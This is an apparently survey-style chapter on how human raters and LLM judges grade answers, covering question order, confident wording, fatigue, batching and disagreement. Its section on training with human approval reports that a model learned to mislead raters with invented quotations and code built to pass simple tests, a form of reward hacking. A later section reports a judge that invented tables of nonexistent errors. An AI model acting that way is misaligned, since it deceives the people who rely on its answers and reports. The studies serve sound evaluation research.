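Developers can test whether a judge knows enough by including answers of known quality. For each legal case, *GPBam* has its judges mark three controls: the official solution, the official solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives the second a high mark is rewarding legal style, and one that gives the third a high mark is rewarding relevant words without any argument. The first control is easier to pass because the judge's prompt already contains the official solution. These controls also cover only the extremes of quality, so developers should add partly correct answers that experts have marked, which are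 closer to what a judge usually grades.

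## Experiments on human raters: order, confident wording and false claims

Perturbation tests also work on human raters, but a rater who remembers grading an answer can't grade it afresh with one feature changed. Most of these experiments therefore compare ratings from different people.

### Which question comes first

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, tested whether the structure of a task changes how people label tweets. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators in that test labelled 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when the question about hate speech came first, and 39.3% when a question about offensive language came first.

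*Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides about this work, shows that the two versions also differed in when the second question appeared. When hate speech came first, annotators saw the offensive language question only if they answered no. When offensive language came first, they saw the hate speech question only if they answered yes. A hurried annotator could therefore save a click by saying yes to hate speech in the first version or no to offensive language in the second, and both shortcuts would widen the gap between versions. Consistent with this explanation, about 18% of tweets got neither label when hate speech came first, compared with 27% when it came second.

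Kern and colleagues removed the shortcut by asking every annotator both questions about each tweet they labeled. They randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts and collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets in each layout.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
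| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

With two screens per tweet, asking about hate speech first raised the share of hate speech labels by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 points in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different tweets, but much of the earlier gap probably came from the skipped question rather than the order.

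Whether the labels appeared on one screen or two mattered more. Annotators applied each label least often when both appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they applied each label more often in the first pass, perhaps because they were tired by the second.

Separate screens clearly change the labels, but it is harder to tell whether the labels are better, because the tweets have no agreed correct label. There is some evidence against the single screen, since models trained on its labels were the worst at predicting offensive language, no matter which layout's labels they were tested on. There was no such pattern for hate speech.

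### How one item changes the score of the next

The items a rater has just seen can also affect the next verdict, an effect psychologists call priming. Slides by Eckman and colleagues report that annotators labelled moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets, but 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. The annotators seem to have judged the later tweets by comparison with the earlier ones.

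The effect can also run the other way. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined existing scores for machine translations, which raters had given on a 100-point slider. They modelled each score as a sum:

score = constant + b × previous score + c × true quality + noise

If the previous item has no influence, b is zero. Among reliable raters it was 0.03, small but statistically clear. A bad translation lowered the score of the next one, whereas hateful tweets had made the next ones seem milder. In two tasks with yes-or-no labels, b was negative, so a yes made another yes less likely. Because the direction depends on the task, a developer can't correct for priming by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

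Averaging scores from more raters reduced the order effect but did not remove it, because all the raters had seen the translations in the same order. With one rater per translation, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. With the average of 15 raters, the gap was 0.12.

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater a separate random order. A translation would then follow a bad one for some raters and a good one for others, so the previous translation's influence would become noise instead of bias. Showing everyone the same shuffled list does not have this effect. The researchers did not test separate orders, but the remedy follows from the statistics and takes little effort. It protects averages rather than single verdicts, so it helps much less when a project collects only one label per item.

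Among reliable raters, b also fell from 0.044 in the first third of a session to 0.015 in the last. They may have needed time to settle on a scale. If so, it could help to start with some practice items and exclude them from the results.

When there are only two possible orders, counterbalancing shows half of the raters answer A first and the other half answer B first, so a preference for the first answer helps both equally. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that answer order swayed people as well as LLM judges. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers also shuffle which model appears as "A", so that raters can't learn to recognise it. Counterbalancing is unsuitable when one order is clearly better. For example, *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators a model's suggested label only after they had chosen their own.

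Randomizing item order helps later analysts only if someone records the orders used. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of why annotators differ, lists item order among the influences it did not account for.

### Confident answers and missed errors

The wording of an answer can also sway a rater. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how a confident tone affects the grading of AI answers, because they knew of no earlier test.

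The first experiment tested what a single quality score measures. Crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. An answer could therefore score well despite containing a false claim that the first group had noticed.

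Hosking and colleagues also planted some answers that belonged to a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant. They also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgements of specific qualities.

For the main experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions for four styles of answer: cautious, as if unfamiliar with the topic; authoritative and persuasive; written in simple language; and written in complex language. They also collected baseline answers with no style instruction, for a total of 1,500 answers. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the answers' quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity.

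The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers contained. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden style instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
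| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found nearly the most there. The crowdworkers reported errors in these answers at about a tenth of the researchers' rate, compared with more than half for cautious answers. Complex language did not significantly affect how many errors the crowdworkers reported.

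The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 300 checked answers were spread over five instructions, so 24.6% is about 14 wrong answers and 12.5% is about six. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased.

Quality scores rose with assertiveness too, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. A correlation can't show whether confident wording raises the score or good answers sound more confident. The hidden instructions are better evidence of a cause, and they had a smaller effect. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than the baseline, and cautious ones scored lowest. Refusals may explain part of the penalty for caution, since they rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

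All five models date from 2023 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones. Later work supports parts of the finding, but none of the experiments below repeats the comparison between crowdworkers and careful checkers on newer models. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people graded several anonymised chatbots over three rounds and often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and other criteria. They relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, but the scoring forms also changed between rounds, so the harder checking may not have been the cause.

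### Reliance on confident wording in four languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) isolated the effect of wording more cleanly. Participants saw a difficult geography question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", which stopped before the answer. They then chose, from the wording alone, whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

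The experiment had 45 bilingual participants for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person answered 30 questions in that language and 30 in English, so differences between the two languages could not come from testing different people. Separately, the researchers used a multiple-choice test of general knowledge to measure how often models were wrong when they expressed strong certainty.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
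|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strongly worded reply | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it expressed strong certainty | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated share both wrong and relied on | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the first two. In Japanese, for example, people would rely on a wrong answer in about 12 of every 100 cases where GPT-4o sounded certain, compared with 55 of every 100 for Llama 3.1-8B, a much weaker model. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions.

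They also leave out how often a model sounds certain. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak, so a Japanese speaker would see fewer confident mistakes than the last row might suggest. But the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is so common in Japanese that it carries less information.

People relied even more on replies that expressed no level of confidence than on strongly worded ones. Readers seem to treat a plain statement as a confident one, so removing phrases such as "I'm certain" would not be enough. Relying on a chatbot differs from grading it, but a rater who accepts a claim without checking it makes a similar choice.

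### Longer answers

Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so this isn't necessarily a bias. A test that pads answers without adding information, like those run on LLM judges, would be clearer evidence.

*Style Over Substance* compared crowdworkers, experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1 as graders of 12 models. Both people and LLM judges tended to favour longer answers, GPT-4 the most and the experts the least. The experts also checked facts more diligently. Their grades gave the models ratings from 832 to 1162 on a chess-style scale, while the crowdworkers' grades gave ratings from 926 to 1086. The top model would beat the bottom one about 87% of the time by the experts' ratings and 72% by the crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' narrower range could come from relying on length instead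 of facts, or from careless grading.

Length may also make people more willing to accept mistakes. Hosking and colleagues cite an analysis of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, 52% of which contained errors. People still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, which the analysis attributed to their wordy, chatty style. The analysis did not compare answers that differed only in length, so it cannot separate the effect of wordiness from that of tone.

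### Training a model on human approval

If raters overlook errors in persuasive answers, a model trained to win their approval might learn to be persuasive instead of correct. Hosking and colleagues saw a hint of this. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. But the models differed in many other ways, so RLHF may not be the cause.

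Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the idea by comparing the same model before and after such training. They used two tasks with known answers:

- **Reading.** The model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
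- **Programming.** The model wrote a program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run their own tests.

For the reading task, the team trained one version of the model on human verdicts about similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. No large set of human verdicts existed for the programming task, so the team rewarded the model when a program passed its two simplest tests. A pilot had shown that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests themselves.

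| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers hardly became more correct. After the model was trained on verdicts about similar arguments, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two options. They had not become lazier, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

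The trained model made up more convincing evidence. In one case it invented quotations containing economic statistics, and the rater replied that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct." It also chose misleading extracts from the real passage and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote.

However, a later reanalysis casts doubt on the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code that made the set-up unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task better. The full write-up reports that when they corrected one of the experiments, the reward hacking disappeared and accuracy rose above 70%. A further run, meant to isolate the effect of cut-off text, kept their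 other corrections, including a newer base model. Accuracy in that run stayed close to chance, but there was still no reward hacking.

The reanalysis measured rewards and accuracy but did not repeat the tests on people. The original experiment is still good evidence that hurried raters accept more wrong answers when the arguments are coherent and the evidence is invented, regardless of how the model came to write them, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the broader point that training on human approval rewards a model for misleading people. The programming result is also narrower than its label suggests, since a model rewarded for passing simple tests will naturally do well with raters who write simple tests.

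### Checking facts separately

In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers missed errors in assertive answers even though they were answering a separate yes-or-no question about facts and their instructions told them to check with Google or Wikipedia. This is partial evidence that asking about factual accuracy separately from overall quality isn't enough to counter the effect of confident wording. The separate question doesn't make raters check, though it still helps a developer see why an answer scored well.

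The order of the questions may matter too. When raters marked errors before scoring quality, their scores matched the marked errors more closely than did scores from people who judged only quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as an unwanted priming effect, but it could be useful to a developer who wants the score to reflect errors. Part of the closer match probably arises simply because the same people supplied both the errors and the scores.

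Lay raters could judge clarity, relevance and conciseness while specialists check the facts. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), an evaluation of healthcare chatbots, raters reported that accuracy was hard to judge but felt more confident about the other three qualities. This supports dividing the work, but the survey measured the raters' confidence, not whether their verdicts were right.

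Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into single claims. For example, "This drug, approved in 1998, lowers blood pressure and is safe in pregnancy" contains three claims, and a rater would mark each one true or false. This would keep raters from accepting a false claim because it appears in a fluent sentence with two true ones. The proposal comes from a position paper that draws on psychology, not from a trial, and it would add a lot of work for long answers. But the usual alternative, a rating scale, has a clear weakness because it relies on raters' impressions. Elangovan and colleagues found that nine of 19 papers sampled from leading medical journals used such scales to measure factual correctness or completeness.

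They also advise testing whether an answer helps people do a task, because people can prefer the less useful option. In one older experiment, participants preferred a two-level menu, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. The developer of an AI that drafts emails could measure how much time users save as well as how much they like the drafts.

### Sources, time and training

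Supplying a source helps only if the rater reads it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Trust usually fell when people checked the references and found them inaccurate. In the paper's own survey of 187 chatbot users, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. These self-reports don't show whether anyone checks more carefully afterwards.

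It is therefore safer for the developer to choose the source and show the relevant extract beside each claim than to rely on references in the answer. Even a genuine source is of limited use when raters don't have time to read it. Wen and colleagues' raters had the full passage but only three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people need about 15 minutes to read.

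Hosking and colleagues' raters had no strict time limit, but they probably worked quickly. They received £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven types of error, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so each pair probably took less than three minutes. Neither experiment varied the time available, so neither directly tested whether more time would help. People without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions, which shows that the task is possible, but they had worked out the answers themselves, without seeing a persuasive argument for the wrong one.

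The evidence for training raters comes from comparing experts with crowdworkers. In *Style Over Substance*, experts favoured long answers less than crowdworkers did. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher empathy scores than trained experts did and agreed with them poorly. But experts and crowdworkers also differ in ways other than training, including their motivation and how they came to do the work.

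Selecting raters with an entry test is cheaper than training them, but it is not enough. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found that crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task still varied in how well they marked errors in texts. Hosking and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using trained raters with incentives for good work. The bonus in the greenhouse gas experiment had no clear effect on accuracy. A proper trial would randomly assign raters from one pool to training or no training, then compare how many planted errors they find in confident and cautious versions of the same answers.

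## Records of long grading jobs: fatigue in people and overload in models

Most experiments on human raters last minutes or hours, but real annotation jobs can run for weeks, long enough for people to tire, lose interest or slowly change their standards. A single agreement figure for the whole job can't show these changes, since an overall kappa of 0.75 could mean steady work throughout, or 0.90 in the first half and 0.60 in the second. With timestamps, an analyst can calculate agreement for each stage of the job and see how fast each person worked. Repeated items show whether an individual has changed, because differences in the text can't explain why someone labels the same item differently in March and in May.

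### Seven batches of Setswana tweets

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, analysed a log in which software had recorded the time of every label. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then worked separately through seven batches of 500.

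Kappa for the whole job was 0.76, which by convention counts as excellent. But it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and the largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. The team used Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, here 1/5. Two annotators therefore chose the same label for about 94% of tweets in the first batch and about 68% in the last.

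Harder tweets don't seem to explain the decline. Kappa was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest, and it was the same whether or not a language-identification program ranked Setswana as the most likely language. These measures would miss irony, however, and most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral.

Speed doesn't explain it either. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in practice to under 9 by the sixth batch, but annotators sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. They also labeled tweets they disagreed about roughly as fast as those they agreed about.

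The order of the labels did change. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 during practice to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear increase for two of the three annotators. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "autopilot", but careful annotators produce runs too. The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and randomly ordering that mix would give an average run of about 1.6. The late runs are only a little longer, and a batch with more neutral tweets could lengthen them even if the annotators stayed attentive.

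The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last annotator's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

### Why the log does not isolate fatigue

The gaps between labels grew as the job went on, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last. The pattern in the table may therefore be partly due to something else that made the early batches go better, such as recent training. Comparing short and long gaps within a single batch would be a fairer test.

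The students' circumstances changed at the same time. They labelled the first three batches during ordinary teaching weeks, the fifth around end-of-quarter deadlines, and the seventh as the semester ended. Deadlines could have tired them, but could also have made them hurry, care less or spread the work over more days.

Raters' standards can also drift when they aren't tired. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark annoying uses of a phrase in research papers for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. The team kept some older papers, which had few annoying uses, in the second batch because earlier research had found that a category's share of a sample can change how readily people apply its label.

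Neither fatigue nor drift easily explains the top of the table. Kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap exceeds a minute, then stays at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day. People's standards don't usually change that much in a few minutes and then hold steady for hours. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, three people who label the same tweet within a minute are within about three to six tweets of one another. That is unlikely to happen 901 times unless they are working through the tweets at the same time and pace. They couldn't see one another's labels in the software, but if they sat together they could have discussed the tweets, in which case some of the near-perfect agreement is conformity. The log has no evidence of such discussion but can't rule it out.

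### Experiments with sessions and breaks

Better evidence on fatigue comes from language testing. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters on four schedules. They scored about 14,000 recordings from TOEFL, an English test. Of these, 5,446 had a "true" score set in advance, so the study could measure accuracy as well as agreement. Raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, more consistent and more productive. The best schedule was a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions.

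The evidence for very short breaks is weaker. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) gave some crowdworkers a comic to read or a small betting game between tasks. Both breaks led people to do more work on a task that involved rating Wikipedia articles, but the game led people to quit a rapid image task. Accuracy did not change significantly on any task. A meta-analysis, *Give me a break!*, found that short breaks reduced fatigue by about 0.35 standard deviations. The estimated gain in performance was 0.16 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.37, which includes zero.

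The largest record of expert work shows no loss of accuracy over a session. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) covers 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women. The share of cancers they caught did not fall during a run of 200 cases without a break of at least 20 minutes. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

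In one arm of the original trial, two specialists read the same cases in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. The change therefore came from the readers, not from easier cases late in the queue. The Setswana log can't be used to separate these two explanations. After a break, the recall rate rose again. The specialists seem to have changed how suspicious a mammogram had to look before they recalled the woman. This is drift, though it did no visible harm here.

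Crowdworkers can be steady too. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), Hata, Krishna and colleagues examined nine million image annotations. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy at describing images fell from 97.9% at the start of their work to 96.6% at the end, which could be months later. However, a comparison over such a long period could miss an hour of poor work at the end of an evening.

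These results may differ from those for the TOEFL raters because the specialists and crowdworkers could stop when they liked. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe an airport experiment in which baggage screeners who worked for 20 minutes found simulated threats no better than those who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks. A developer who sets fixed shifts has more reason to keep sessions short than one whose raters can leave at any time.

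Some projects set strict limits on annotators' workloads. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of 3,000 labelled memes, annotators worked in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with compulsory breaks of 10 to 15 minutes, and each labelled about 40 to 50 memes a day. The team chose the daily cap after annotators reported that their attention faded beyond it, but did not compare it with a longer day. Software could also send work to whoever is least tired, as Mortágua (2025) proposes in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*. Mortágua tested this with simulated annotators and assumed that fatigue lowers their performance by 2% or 4%, so the results can't show how much it would help real annotators.

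### Many items in one request

The nearest equivalent to fatigue in an LLM judge is overload, which happens when a single request contains too many items or too much text. Fatigue doesn't build up across requests, because a new request carries nothing over from the last one.

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a spelling mistake, a reversed claim such as "robust" changed to "fragile", and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

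| Papers given to the model | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Two papers, one at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| One batch of 3 and one of 7 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Six batches of 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the last condition, the model returned neat tables of made-up errors instead of reporting that it had failed. The tables included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers and the supposed original wording. A developer who read only the tables could not have told these errors from real findings.

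Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to batch size, but their own figures make that doubtful. The model found 15 of 21 errors (71%) in the batch of seven papers, and one extra paper is unlikely to explain a fall to 3%. The team acknowledges that the model may have failed to open many of the papers, which it had to fetch from web addresses. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can invent findings when something goes wrong, but it tested only one model, once per condition, which is too little to estimate reliably how many papers are too many.

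A cleaner test varies only the number of criteria per request. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether work met specific criteria, and compared the verdicts with human labels. The work included research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and logs of AI coding agents averaging 49,400 tokens. The table shows how balanced accuracy on the coding logs changed, in points, for five of the six judges when a request contained more than one criterion.

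| Criteria per request | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Kimi K2.6 | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −9.5 | −20.0 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −27.8 | −19.3 | +6.6 | −25.6 | −11.5 |
| 4 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.4 | −31.3 | −15.7 |
| 5 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −21.7 | −19.7 | −25.8 |

All six judges lost accuracy when given four or five criteria at once. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8 on the full set of coding logs with one criterion at a time, so losing 35 points would leave it no better than chance. The individual figures are noisy because they come from only about 170 verdicts. Peng and colleagues also replaced unreadable verdicts with random ones, so part of the loss may come from garbled output rather than bad judgement. On the shorter research reports, the changes were small, from −6.5 to +2.3 points.

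The strength of the judge also matters. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that putting all the criteria in one request lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. They measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three larger models, not of people. The smaller of their two judges, a 3-billion-parameter model, also became more lenient, especially on criteria early or midway through the list. The 20-billion-parameter judge changed much less.

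Short texts are far easier to batch. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 3,962 tweets that trained people had already labelled, with between 1 and 1,000 tweets per request. With 100 tweets per request, six models lost less than 2 points of accuracy and cost over 80% less to run. At 250 or more, two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that some larger batch size was more accurate than one text per request in more than half of its configurations.

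Pipal and colleagues also separated the effect of a prompt's length from the effect of the amount of work it requires. Asking 25 questions about each tweet instead of one lowered most models' scores by 1.6 to 6.1 points. Models did as well on a four-question prompt padded with background text to the length of the 25-question prompt as they did on the short four-question prompt. But the padding was only a few thousand tokens, and the models could ignore it, whereas a judge grading a coding log has to search the text for evidence on every criterion.

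Even short batches can leave items without usable labels on particular tasks, though missing labels are easier to notice than invented ones. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that, with ten items per request, Gemma 4 26B returned unusable output for 72% of the items in one political science task, and GPT-5.5 did so for 68% in another.

### Catching a decline during the job

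Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend calculating agreement after every batch, which would have exposed the Setswana problem by the fifth batch. This requires no additional labeling if several people already label each item. Shuffling the items across batches first keeps the comparison between batches fair.

They also suggest that all annotators finish a batch within 48 hours or label together online. If every tweet with a gap of more than a day had reached the next group's 0.80, overall kappa would have risen from 0.76 to about 0.85. This estimate is generous because it assumes the gap caused the disagreement. Live sessions also make it easier for annotators to influence one another, so the sessions would need a rule against discussing items before everyone has answered.

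Hidden repeats can help distinguish drift from carelessness. Suppose a rater sees 50 earlier tweets again and changes 10 labels. If nine of the changes go from negative to neutral, the rater's standard has probably shifted, and discussing the guidelines may correct it. If the changes go in all directions, the rater is more likely to be tired or guessing, and a break makes more sense. The repeats should come from weeks earlier and look like ordinary items, or the rater may remember the first answer. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), which repeated reference images throughout its labelling sessions, cautions that stable agreement on them does not show that the labels are correct.

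Measuring correctness requires items with known answers, like the pre-scored TOEFL recordings or the simulated threats that airports mix into baggage scans. An attention check is a very easy item of this kind, such as a line in the text that tells the rater to choose "neutral". It catches people who have stopped reading, but not people who read carefully and apply the wrong standard. A small number of test items also gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. With 25 items, the score of a rater who is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the test can reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a slight decline.

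Once a worker has proved reliable, it is safer to reduce the number of these checks than to stop them. Hata and colleagues argue that developers can relax the checks at that point, since accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of the work to within 3.4 points on average. But the Setswana annotators also started well, and their agreement still fell.

For LLM judges, the safest default for long documents is one document and one criterion per request. Developers who want to batch short items can first run a trial in which the judge labels a few hundred items both singly and in batches, then compare both sets of results with human labels. They should plant errors in the real job as well as the trial, since a judge that handles the trial may still fail to open a file later. Software can also check that every item received a verdict and that every passage the judge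 quotes appears in the document. The quotation check catches invented passages, but it can't find errors that the judge missed.

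## Studies of disagreement: subjective questions and cultural differences

Annotators can disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as mislabeling a tweet when tired, or because two attentive people honestly differ about a subjective question, such as whether a joke is offensive. Developers have good reason to remove errors, but removing honest disagreement would discard information about how people react to the joke. Both kinds of disagreement lower kappa, so developers can't distinguish them from an agreement score alone.

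### Telling mistakes from differences of opinion

One way to separate differences of opinion from careless mistakes is to ask the same people again. Someone with a settled view should give the same answer, whereas a careless mistake usually won't recur.

Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had three annotators rate 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again, including 220 where one annotator's original score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. The two annotators' original scores for the 250 texts had correlated only weakly. Their new scores correlated at 0.68, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own original scores (0.58 and 0.42). Much of the original disagreement was therefore not a stable difference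 of opinion.

Some improvement was inevitable, because selecting the texts with the largest disagreements also selects the worst rating mistakes. Rating ordinary texts again would help less. The annotators' stated confidence did not help identify which texts to rate again, as it had almost no correlation with disagreement (−0.09).

Vague instructions are another source of disagreement. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges score emotional-support conversations, then rewrote the rubric so that judges counted specific things. This reduced the spread between strong judges' scores by 85% but hardly changed the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a weak judge. Clearer wording helps only a judge that can apply it. It can also narrow the question, since judges might agree perfectly on how many pieces of advice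 a reply contains without knowing whether the advice was welcome.

### A 60–40 split that a majority vote hides

Suppose 100 people, 60 from group X and 40 from group Y, rate two jokes. The table shows how many people find each joke offensive.

| | Group X (60 people) | Group Y (40 people) | Everyone | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke 1 | 0 | 40 | 40% | Not offensive |
| Joke 2 | 24 | 16 | 40% | Not offensive |

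A dataset that keeps only the majority label records no disagreement about either joke. Keeping the 40% figure preserves the disagreement, but the two jokes still look the same. Recording who gave each rating is the only way to show that joke 1 offends everyone in group Y and nobody in group X, while joke 2 splits both groups 60 to 40.

An LLM judge trained on majority labels could match those labels on 100% of jokes like joke 1 while contradicting every member of group Y. The majority label also depends on whom the developer recruits. With 40 people from group X and 60 from group Y, the label for joke 1 would change to "offensive" without anyone changing their mind.

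### One standard or many views

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to handle subjective questions. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one written standard, whatever their own views. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views and the developer keeps the range of answers.

To show the difference, the team randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The agreement measures in the table include Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

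| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators who were asked about "criteria" but given only a short definition agreed no more than those who gave their personal views, so the higher agreement came from the detailed guidelines.

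Prescriptive labelling suits a company that has to enforce a policy, because a moderation system that followed each rater's personal view would treat similar posts differently. Written guidelines also make the standard visible, so outsiders can challenge it. With guidelines in place, disagreement between raters is useful for quality control because it points to a careless rater or a gap in the rules. However, good guidelines are hard to write, never cover every case, and may leave out the views of people who did not help write them.

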